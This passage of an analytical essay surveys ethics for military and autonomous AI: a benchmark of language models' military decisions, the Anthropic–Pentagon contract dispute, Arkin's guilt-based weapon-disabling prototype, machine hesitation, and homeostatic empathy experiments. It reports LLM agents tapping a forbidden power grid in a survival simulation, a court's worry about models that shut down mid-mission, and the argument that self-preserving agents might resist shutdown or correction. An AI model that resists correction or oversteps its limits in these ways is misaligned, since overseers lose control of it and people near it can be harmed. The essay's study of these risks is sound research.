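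Asking models to reason in writing before answering raised compliance slightly, by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that could do this. Models handled conflicting intelligence poorly. When 40% of the tactical details contradicted one another, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to use one report and ignore the rest, which is dangerous if that report is an old file that lists a school as a military site.

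The ranking of the top models is less certain than the table suggests. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models being ranked. In a check on 27 scenarios, the judges individually agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time, so a gap of a few points may mean little. The gap of more than 35 points between the large and small models is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

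### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is meant to produce a more general test for autonomous systems. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down into testable parts, devise ways to quantify them, and build a prototype evaluation system. Such a system might rate a drone as ready to patrol an empty runway but not to search an inhabited building.

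The seven contractors are each trying a different approach. Arizona State University is working with the University of New South Wales (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). The Virginia company CoVar has an $8 million contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, 2024). These announcements date from the start of the work and describe aims rather than results.

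The contractors will have to decide what counts as a right answer. In the invented case of the ammunition depot, Officers A and B agreed on every fact and still reached opposite verdicts. A benchmark could score a system on how often it agrees with most experienced commanders, or reward it for noticing that reasonable people disagree and asking a human. A system that always follows the majority would do well on the first benchmark and badly on the second, so the number DARPA wants will partly reflect the contractors' view of good judgement.

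### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government began fighting over what the military could use Anthropic's models for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's account of how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), directed the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer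 ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Defence officials argued that military operations take place in grey zones and that a company's conditions could get in the way of a mission, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic objected that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, but it did not reject such weapons in principle. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026), the company accepted that they might prove "critical for national defense".

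US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. Anthropic wanted a limit stricter than the law, so the disagreement was not about whether Claude should obey the laws of war. The phrase also leaves open who decides what is lawful, which Opinio Juris calls worrying because of how the current administration interprets its duties under international law.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws. In August, US District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals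 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

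### A contract compared with a trained disposition

The ban in Anthropic's contracts limited what the military could do with Claude but did not change how Claude responded to requests. News coverage easily confuses the contractual limits with the model's behavior, and so does the court's remark about models that shut down, since a contract clause cannot by itself shut down a model mid-mission.

A contract can forbid some military uses of a language model that training can hardly prevent. For example, an officer might use a model to label vehicles in aerial photographs while other software sends the labels straight to a missile. The model receives only the photographs, so it has no way to detect whether a person will review its labels. But a trained model may refuse to help disguise soldiers as civilians even if no contract mentions disguises.

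A company can enforce a contractual limit only if it learns of a breach, and a government can respond by finding another supplier. The Wire concludes that Anthropic's limits did not bind the state once it decided the terms were unacceptable. A trained disposition can outlast the contract if the customer keeps a copy of the model, but a customer with access to the weights may be able to remove the disposition with further training.

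Outsiders can check a contract more easily than a model's training, because a court can read it. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a model's safeguards work or are largely for show without information about how the company trains its models or how someone might override the safeguards. Tests like *WARBENCH* help show whether safeguards work, but only for the version of the model tested. An army that wanted reliable limits would need both contractual limits and trained safeguards, along with access to test the exact model it was going to use.

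### Asimov-like commands for every model

A more ambitious proposal would put the same limits into all AI models. Open Forum's *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) takes its inspiration from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. The article suggests that all developers put three commands into their models' "foundational codes":

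- Never kill a human being, except in self-defence.
- Always try to work for the betterment of mankind, unless this would break the first command.
- When in doubt about whether an action would break either of these commands, do nothing and ask.

Developers could put the three commands in the instructions a language model receives before each conversation, or train the model to follow them. Language models have no foundational code in which three sentences would automatically control everything else. The experiment by Mavi and colleagues suggests that written instructions can help a great deal, though more with some models than others. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model could also delete those instructions.

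The exception for self-defence raises a bigger problem, because the command does not specify whose defence counts. If the machine may defend itself, a drone could kill a soldier who tries to shoot it down, which would remove the advantage Arkin sees in an expendable robot. If the machine may defend people, it could shoot a gunman attacking a family, which seems closer to the article's intended meaning. But if it may defend a country, the command would permit most of what happens in war, since governments usually describe their wars as defensive.

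On the narrower readings, the ban is much stricter than the laws of war, which allow soldiers to attack enemy troops who are asleep or retreating. The article says that a robot might have refused to kill Ali Khamenei, Iran's former leader, but that the ban may be worthwhile even so. An army at war is unlikely to agree. The ban may also not cover software that only advises people, because a model that ranks targets for an officer does not itself kill anyone.

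"The betterment of mankind" is even vaguer than "reasonable precautions", the phrase that troubles Schieman. The article concedes that knowing what is good for humankind would take a lot of wisdom, and that robots might often sit idle waiting for instructions.

The command to stop and ask is the most useful of the three. It resembles the legal duty to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, and the naval design that has a human confirm the identity of a suspected warship. But it would need a working communications link, and the model would have to detect its own uncertainty. In *WARBENCH*, models that were missing much of the relevant information did not reliably become cautious or ask for clarification. They often relied on simple comparisons, such as which side had more troops. Developers would have to correct this behavior through training before the command could do much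 good.

The article predicts that a group of countries will lead, much as happened with the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. These commands would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear material, because nobody can yet confirm from a model's weights that it will obey. A government could also show inspectors one model and load another onto its drones.

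## Built-in guilt and hesitation

A legal filter or a trained refusal can only stop an attack before it happens. Some unlawful or mistaken attacks will get through because a map is out of date or a blast is larger than predicted. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype that responds to such mistakes. The prototype stores a number that stands for guilt and raises it when an attack does more harm than expected. As the number grows, the prototype switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

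### How the guilt value rises

Criticism from operators or other friendly forces raises the value, and so does the robot's own assessment of the damage. After each attack, the robot estimates the harm from its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It compares this estimate with the one that the ethical governor made before allowing the attack. It does so separately for casualties among non-combatants, casualties among friendly forces and damage to civilian buildings. If d is the observed harm of one kind, d̂ the predicted harm and t a tolerance set in advance, the value rises when

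d − d̂ > t

With t set at zero for non-combatants, one more death than predicted is enough.

An error in the forecast triggers guilt, rather than the harm itself. In the convoy scenario, the governor predicted that the bomb would kill the people in the taxi and allowed the strike. If they died as predicted, the robot's own assessment would add no guilt, although an operator could still criticise the attack.

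To calculate how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model that predicts how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the guilt-inducing power of the event, and θ is a threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important. It was 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. To get β, the adaptor multiplies four quantities by weights, adds them up and then adds an amount that comes from operator input. The team chose these weights arbitrarily for its demonstration:

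| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

The designers group the robot's weapons by destructive power and give each group a guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the guilt value passes a group's threshold, those weapons are disabled for the rest of the mission. At the maximum value, all weapons are disabled and the robot can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance. A single friendly casualty immediately raises the value to the maximum.

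The value never falls during a mission, even if the robot behaves well afterwards. An operator may be able to override the restriction, but must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. Otherwise the robot stays disarmed until people have reviewed what happened.

### Two strikes in a simulation

In the published demonstration, an uncrewed helicopter patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance and the maximum guilt is 100. In the first zone the helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two non-combatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The adaptor calculates

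0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is above the threshold for the bombs, so the robot continues with only its missiles and gun. In the second zone it fires Hellfire missiles, which again harm more non-combatants than predicted. The guilt value reaches 100, which deactivates all the weapons.

The two deaths themselves account for only 2 of the 77 points inside the brackets. Another 50 come from underestimating civilian casualties by one step, from none to low. The written definition, however, counts excess casualties rather than steps. If the team had entered 2 instead of 1, the total would have been 95.25, and the first strike would almost have disarmed the robot.

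The system also counts importance twice. The governor allows more civilian harm when a target matters more, and the adaptor then discounts the guilt for any harm beyond that limit. On a high-importance mission, the first strike would have added only 38.5 points, so disarming the robot would take three mistakes of that size instead of two.

These numbers are placeholders that anyone could change. A harder problem is that the adaptor depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the demonstration, troops happened to be close enough to find the bodies. If a robot far from friendly forces mistook civilians for soldiers, it would probably count the dead as soldiers in its damage assessment, and its guilt would stay at zero.

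The adaptor also does not identify what went wrong. Switching to a smaller weapon helps if the blast was too large, but not if the robot attacked the wrong people. After a misidentification, it would make more sense to raise the certainty the robot needs before it fires. The design includes a review after the mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but the team had not built that part.

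Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor modestly, arguing that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. That seems right for civilians near the target, but less clearly so for troops or villagers who were relying on the robot to protect them when its weapons shut off.

### Why guilt, and not anger or fear

Arkin and colleagues picked guilt from psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions. Guilt, shame and embarrassment are directed at oneself, whereas anger, contempt and disgust involve condemning other people. Guilt is about a particular act rather than the whole agent, as shame is, so it gives the agent something specific to change. According to Moral Machines' *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009), Arkin also considered remorse and compassion.

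Guilt was also more practical to build in than compassion, because a mathematical model of guilt already existed and included a threshold, while there were few usable models of compassion. Arkin and colleagues add that much of the compassion a robot needs is already in the laws of war, so a robot that obeys them strictly shows compassion for civilians and the wounded. This is only partly convincing. A soldier who spares a terrified conscript he could lawfully shoot shows compassion that the law doesn't demand, but the governor would let the robot fire if its orders required it.

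Arkin reports that 59% of respondents to the project's online survey thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot, 49% thought guilt would be, and three quarters were against anger.

Arkin's decision to leave out anger and fear follows from his argument about human failings. He quotes Michael Walzer's warning that fear and hysteria "press us toward fearful measures and criminal behavior". Fear helps a soldier stay alive, but Arkin's robot is expendable, so fear would be of little use to it.

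Arkin's later plans for moral emotions were mostly for civilian robots. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he hopes to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children or elderly people.

### A counter rather than remorse

Arkin and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the robot feels no remorse. They explain in a footnote that "guilt" refers to a variable and does not imply that the robot feels anything. The mechanism is closer to penalty points on a driving licence, which can take a dangerous driver off the road without requiring remorse. Calling the variable "guilt" encourages people to expect more than this from the machine.

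LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objects that guilt software becomes active only after an atrocity, so it does not protect the first victims. He also doubts that a literal-minded robot could apply the lesson to other situations, since few on the battlefield are identical, and asks how many atrocities it would need to learn from.

His first point is correct and serious. The second applies more to the learning stage, which has not been built, than to the working prototype, which only removes weapons and does not recognise similar situations. The adaptor's guilt comes in degrees, contrary to his complaint that guilt in Arkin's scheme is either true or false.

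A defender can reply that guilt is useful to people partly because it corrects their mistakes, and a machine could have that function without the feeling. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* develops this argument. Robots that work among people cannot rely on fixed rules, because human behaviour is too varied, so they will have to learn. They will also make mistakes, so they need something that prompts them to revise what they have learned. In people, criticism causes guilt, and guilt leads them to reconsider how they judged the situation. The article calls the mechanical equivalent "machine guilt" and says it requires three things:

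- The robot can represent that it did something wrong.
- It can represent how serious the wrong was.
- These representations cause it to change how it evaluates the actions open to it in future.

Built-in guilt and hesitation do not require pain. The article compares the case with human pain, in which the sensation can be separated from its unpleasantness, and leaves open whether existing learning methods could produce machine guilt. According to the article, a robot capable of guilt could also be blamed and punished in some form.

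The 2009 prototype falls short of guilt even by the functional standard, because its adaptor lacks the third feature, though it has a rough version of the first two. After the bombing, the helicopter has lost its bombs but evaluates an identical target exactly as it did before.

The functional argument is a good answer to the claim that a machine must suffer before it can improve. It is less satisfying for the families of the dead, who may want somebody to understand what was done to them. It also leaves out a large part of what guilt does for people, who often refrain from an act because they expect to feel guilty about it.

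### Applying guilt before the harm

Designers can imitate that anticipation by putting the penalty into training. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of simulated agents to choose between a safe payment and a gamble that affected both of them. An agent lost reward if its gamble left its partner with less than the gamble's average payoff. The size of the penalty depended on a weight that they estimated from an experiment with 40 people. They compared how much participants' happiness fell when their own choice made a partner lose with how much it fell when the partner had made the choice.

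Without a penalty, the agents chose the safe payment 10.1% of the time. The share rose to 15.0% with a penalty weight of 0.5, 39.8% with a weight of 1 and 45.9% with the human estimate of 1.118. People chose the safe payment 48.4% of the time.

The experiment shows that a guilt penalty can make agents more careful before anyone loses, at least in a simple game. The evidence that the human estimate was what mattered is much weaker. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the true value could easily be zero, and Mehta and Shah trained each version from only one random starting point. The share of safe choices also rose steadily with the weight, as one would expect if any larger penalty produced more caution. Training a weapon this way would move its first mistakes into a simulator, but it would help on the battlefield only if the simulated civilians resembled real ones.

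Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave a guilt variable to language models instead. Four copies of a model had to survive 13 turns in a simulation by drawing power from a shared battery. They could also tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Tapping it raised a variable named Cortisol, while sharing power with another copy raised one named Endorphin. Above a threshold, the program added a written description of the state to what the model read before its next decision.

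This cut use of the forbidden grid by 54% in the best case, and some agents also apologised or gave others power without being told to. But the guilt came only after the first offence, and the models received it as text, so they may simply have responded to a strong hint about what to do.

An apology from such a model is poor evidence that it feels remorse or will behave differently. *From Apology to Action* (2026) found in experiments that language-model agents sometimes refused again to cooperate after expressing regret, and even after compensation. The experiments do not establish that the agents felt remorse.

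### Machines that hesitate

A pause before firing could spare the first victims, which the adaptor cannot do. In the opinion article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025) argue that machines can run repeated checks but "cannot pause for ethical reflection", and they call for a new human right to hesitation. Despite its title, the article does not propose a machine that hesitates, and it does not specify what would trigger a pause or how long one would last.

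Engineers could still build in a simpler kind of pause. If a drone's certainty about a target fell just short of the required threshold, or a person entered the area, it could circle, look from another angle and ask an operator. If doubt remained after a fixed time, it would hold fire. Arkin's design already includes the second look. This pause might save the same lives that hesitation would, though Almeida and colleagues would call it verification.

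The harm from hesitating depends on what happens during the delay. In an invented example, a drone sees a lorry that has an 80% chance of being a rocket launcher and a 20% chance of carrying a family of four. Attacking at once would kill 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 civilians on average. Suppose that a 20-second pause lets the drone recognise a family's lorry three times out of four, which cuts the expected civilian deaths to 0.2. But if the lorry is a launcher, it may fire during the pause and kill five people. If the chance of that is 10%, the pause adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 expected deaths, fewer than the 0.6 it prevents, so waiting is better, but at 20% it adds 0.8 and waiting is worse.

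Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the risks of holding fire and of firing too soon. In 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. Holding fire is less dangerous when a ship has no crew to lose, which is why Arkin thinks robots can wait. But he also expects militaries to leave more decisions to machines as the pace of battle rises, and a long pause would give up the speed that makes machines attractive.

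A badly designed pause might also never end. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots that keep planning without moving, because at each step doing nothing looks slightly better than committing to one of several similar options. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that a machine which almost always deliberates for too long has in effect chosen inaction, and should not count as moral. Inaction is usually the safer failure for an attack drone over a town, but not for a system defending the town from rockets. Designers would therefore have to set a time limit and decide what the machine does when time runs out.

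Almeida and colleagues want a human right to hesitate, which would leave the pause to people instead of building it into the weapon. They worry that people who work alongside fast automated weapons will also stop hesitating. They do not say who would hold the right or how it would be enforced, but an army could guarantee operators a minimum time to examine each target and let them refuse without penalty. That would work only for weapons that wait for an operator, and commanders would be tempted to shorten the time whenever the enemy was firing faster.

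## Giving a machine a stake in its own survival

Arkin's ethical adaptor can disable a robot's bombs, but the robot was never trying to keep them, so the prospect of losing them doesn't make it more careful. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose machines that do have something to lose, though their proposal is about robots and AI in general, not weapons.

### A body that can come to harm

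Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as engineers often do, leaves open whose goals they are. Guided missiles and chess programs pursue goals that people gave them, whereas an animal has its own goal of staying alive. It does this through homeostasis, keeping internal states such as energy and temperature within the range it needs to function. Feelings such as hunger reflect how well this is going and guide what the animal does next. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine with something like homeostasis might gain a similar source of motivation.

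Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes how the machine might work. Its body would be made of soft materials, because a small cut does no harm to a metal robot. Embedded sensors would detect damage, such as a tear in the robot's skin. A neural network would combine these readings with what the robot sees and hears, so that it could learn which situations tend to come before damage. The robot would then repair itself or stay out of danger. For example, if a jet of steam burned a boiler-room robot shortly after a valve started to hiss, the robot could learn to move away from hissing valves without anyone writing a rule about them.

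This flexibility is much of the appeal, since Arkin's governor can apply only the rules in its database. But the burn gives the robot no reason to warn an engineer standing beside the valve. Man and Damasio recognise this problem, but doubt that a highly intelligent robot with feelings would be dangerous if it also had empathy. They offer two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They list the robot's own well-being first, where Asimov's laws put self-protection last, and rely on "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" to make it behave ethically.

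The obligatory link to other people's feelings fits awkwardly with another of their hopes, that the machine would discover its basic goals and values for itself. A robot might well discover that steam is bad for it, but designers would have to install the link, so the value that matters most to everyone else would still come from the designers.

Man and Damasio are cautious about whether the robots would feel anything. Nerdist quotes them suggesting that robots might benefit merely from acting "as if they have feeling". If the robots did feel, they could presumably suffer too. The review *Artificial consciousness* mentions a call to halt research on conscious machines until 2050 because of this risk. The case for safety depends only on how the machine behaves, so designers with the choice would do better to build one that does not feel.

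The University of Southern California, where Damasio works, received a US patent on the idea in October 2024. *Machines with feeling analogues* (Damasio and Man, 2024) describes a soft or flexible housing, sensors that monitor the housing and its surroundings, and a neural network that uses both kinds of data. The abstract mentions neither homeostasis nor empathy. The patent thus covers the body more clearly than the moral mechanism, and it does not show that anyone has made either work.

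### The comparison with sociopaths

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Damasio and Man co-wrote four years after the original proposal, argues that AI without this kind of vulnerability is dangerous. It objects that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and performing suitable responses. A system trained this way can detect that a person is upset and produce a sympathetic sentence, but nothing bad happens to the system when the person suffers. The researchers think this promotes sociopathic behaviour, and they call for AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic.

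Crable (2026), in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, makes the comparison for a general audience. Human sociopaths can learn how to respond to other people's emotions without sharing them, and this skill does little to stop them from doing harm. Damasio told her that an AI with real empathy would have to act as though whatever hurts or helps other people were happening to it too.

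Crable also reports early work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student who prompts chatbots to adopt antisocial personalities. Lulla found this disturbingly easy, whereas strongly prosocial prompts produced behaviour that was "just kind of neutral", though the article gives no figures. This might mean that performed empathy is shallow, but the chatbots had probably already had safety training, which may have left them less room to get better than to get worse.

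The comparison supports only half of the conclusion that Christov-Moore and colleagues draw from it. Human sociopaths have bodies, feel pain and, as Crable notes, fear the consequences of their actions for themselves. They already have a stake in their own survival, but it doesn't make them care about anyone else. They lack the link between other people's suffering and their own.

Sociopaths are also dangerous partly because they want things for themselves. A chatbot that feels nothing may lack that motive. If designers gave it a drive to preserve itself but failed to tie that drive to concern for others, they would make it more like a sociopath. The philosophical paper *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* examines the related claim that only a robot with emotions could be a full moral agent, but a machine could be safe or dangerous without being one.

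Crable describes a version of Damasio's idea in which bad actions would destabilise variables that represent the machine's health and good actions would stabilise them. This would give the machine a reason to behave well, but someone would have to specify which actions are bad. A weapon whose health fell whenever it attacked a hospital would still have to recognise the hospital, as Arkin's governor must.

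### From vulnerability to care

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), the newest statement of the theory, tries to explain why a vulnerable machine might come to care about others without such a list. It defines a terminal state as one from which an agent can never act again. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its sensors, motors or decision-making make such a state more likely. The paper's main concept, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions can influence the future. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period will therefore avoid destruction, even without a separate reward for survival.

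Other agents can widen or narrow a machine's options. A rescue robot in a collapsed building can reach more rooms if the firefighter beside it can still lift beams, so it has a reason to keep the firefighter safe. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent never controls even its own body perfectly, which blurs the line between itself and its surroundings. An agent might therefore come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself, and so protect it.

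Under the first of these arguments, a robot's care for people depends on their usefulness to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues include eldercare among their intended settings, along with disaster response and space missions, but a frail patient can do little to widen a robot's options. The second argument might cover a patient who had worked with the robot for a long time, but it applies less strongly to a stranger.

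Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect these agents to be wary of drastic actions, because an agent cannot learn from a mistake it cannot undo. This is plausible where the agent itself would suffer the consequences, but killing a person is irreversible for the victim and may not narrow the killer's options. They acknowledge another risk, that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous.

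As evidence, they cite a simulation of an agent and its pet. The agent's only aim was to keep its future as varied as possible, yet it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more. It did this when its representation of the situation included the pet's states, so the designers had in effect decided that the pet's freedom would count. They also cite an experiment that bears more directly on Man and Damasio's obligatory link.

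### Two agents and one food supply

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether self-regulating agents would help each other. They used homeostatic reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to bring its internal state closer to where it should be. The agent's drive, D, is a number for how far away that state is. After each step the agent receives

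reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Eating when hungry lowers the drive and earns a reward, while becoming hungrier costs the agent something.

The simplest test imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has access to food, and the other, the Partner, does not. Each has either high or low energy. At each step the Possessor either eats the food, which sets its own energy to high, or passes it, which sets the Partner's to high. An agent with high energy that receives no food drops to low with probability 0.1 and stays low until it eats. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the game restarts.

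Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. In two of them they coupled the agents by adding part of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own:

D = D_self + w × D_partner, with w = 0.5

They trained each version 20 times, with these results:

| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner's drive | Kept both agents going |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
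| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, by sharing very often |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sharing more selectively |

Neither self-regulation alone nor observing the Partner's hunger led the Possessor to help. A coupled Possessor that couldn't observe the Partner learned to supply more food than necessary, presumably to be safe. One that could observe the Partner was more likely to pass food when the Partner was hungry.

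The cognitive version is a reasonable model of the sociopath in the 2023 argument because it has its own needs and accurate information about someone else's, but no reason to act on that information.

### One decision worked through

Yoshida and Man's calculations show how the coupling changes the Possessor's choice. They calculate drive as the negative natural logarithm of a state's desirability. They set desirability at 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy, so the drive is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

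Suppose the Possessor is high and the Partner is low. If the Possessor eats, its own drive at the next step is 0.05. If it shares, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low, so its expected drive is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 ≈ 0.35

Without coupling, the Possessor does better to eat. With coupling, eating leaves a total of 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55, because the Partner is still hungry. Sharing leaves a lower total, 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37, so the Possessor shares.

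The same calculation for other starting points gives these expected drives:

| Possessor and Partner | Action | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Coupled drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low | Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| High and low | Share | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Both low | Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Both low | Share | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.02 |
| Both high | Eat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
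| Both high | Share | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

If both have low energy, the Possessor feeds itself first. Its energy is then high and the Partner's is still low, so it shares at the next step.

The exact desirability values turn out not to matter. Let G be the gap between the low and high drives. For a Possessor that is high with a Partner that is low, sharing raises its own expected drive by 0.1 × G and lowers the Partner's by G. The coupled drive counts the second change w times, so sharing is better whenever

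w > 0.1

which is simply the chance that the Possessor will go hungry as a result. If both are low, sharing means that the Possessor stays hungry for certain, and it puts the Partner first only if w is greater than 1. At w = 0.5 the agent will accept a small risk to itself for the Partner's sake, but not a certain loss of the same size.

Although these figures cover only one step and the trained agents maximised reward over many, the figures still explain the main result. As Yoshida and Man point out in their own analysis of the game, an uncoupled Possessor can only lose by sharing, so the first two versions could hardly have learned to share.

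### Distance, injury and rescue

Two harder games produced the same pattern. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, had already reported the pattern.

In the first, the Possessor moves along a row of five positions with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. Energy is now a continuous number with an ideal level of zero, and the drive is the square of the distance from that level. Energy falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, so a meal lasts about 33 steps. A round trip to the Partner takes about ten steps, so one Possessor can easily feed itself and the Partner, but only coupled Possessors learned to do so.

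Overfeeding does some harm in this game, so information about the Partner's energy is more useful. Feeding a Partner whose energy is −0.7 lowers the coupled drive by 0.065, while feeding one already at zero raises it by 0.005. A coupled Possessor that could not observe the Partner fed it at many different energy levels.

In the second game, both agents move freely around a field. An agent can no longer move if its energy falls below −0.7, and either agent may have an accident that leaves it stranded. In one recorded run with coupled agents, an agent collected food and carried it back to its immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to help.

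This last game comes closest to what Man and Damasio proposed. Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable body as one whose condition affects the agent's ability to look after itself. In the first two games, a hungry agent can eat or fetch food as well as a full one, so only the field game meets this definition, and even there the body is little more than a single number. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) gives a simulated agent health, damage and death, but it too leaves out the harder physical case, in which the environment can wear down an agent's sensors, motors and computing hardware. None of these simulations tests the soft robot in the original proposal.

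### Where the concern came from

In the experiments, concern for others came from the coupling term that the designers added. The agents did not develop it by reflecting on their own hunger or by seeing another agent's hunger. Yoshida and Man conclude that self-regulating agents need an additional coupling mechanism. Their result supports the second of Man and Damasio's rules much better than the first.

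The comparison does not even show that the agent needs a stake in its own survival, because it has no version in which the Possessor's drive depends on the Partner alone. Such a Possessor would have fed the Partner readily, though it would probably have neglected itself and ended the game early. An engineer could prevent that neglect with an ordinary instruction to recharge when the battery runs low, as many household robots already do. This alternative matters for weapons because Arkin's case for robots depends on their being expendable.

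But the experiments do not fairly test whether self-interest could lead to care in the long run. The agents are rewarded only for changes in drive, not for surviving. The first game ends for both agents if the Partner starves, but a well-fed Possessor that keeps eating earns zero at every step. It loses nothing when the game ends, so it has no selfish reason to keep the Partner alive.

The field game gives an agent a better selfish reason to rescue its partner, since it may need rescuing later. But Yoshida and Man's agents discounted future rewards too steeply for this to matter. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for less than 0.01% of an immediate one, and an agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps on average. The 2025 theory by Christov-Moore and colleagues concerns agents that plan over long periods, so testing it would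 require such agents.

Even if far-sighted agents did learn to help, they might do so only while they expected something in return. A patient or a wounded civilian needs the kind of concern shown by the coupled Possessor, which feeds a Partner that can never do anything for it.

### Reading another agent's condition

In the main experiments, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level. Real machines would have to infer how others are doing from what they can observe, so Yoshida and Man added a version in which the agents show outward expressions, much as an animal's face may show pain.

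Each agent has a fixed function, the encoder, that turns its internal state into an expression of five numbers. The Possessor has access to both its own state and its own expression, so it can train a second function, the decoder, to infer the state from the expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy. In the coupled versions, it adds half of the drive implied by that estimate to its own drive.

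This table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 trials. "Raw" means the Possessor observed the expression itself, and "decoded" means it observed the estimated energy.

| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
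| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
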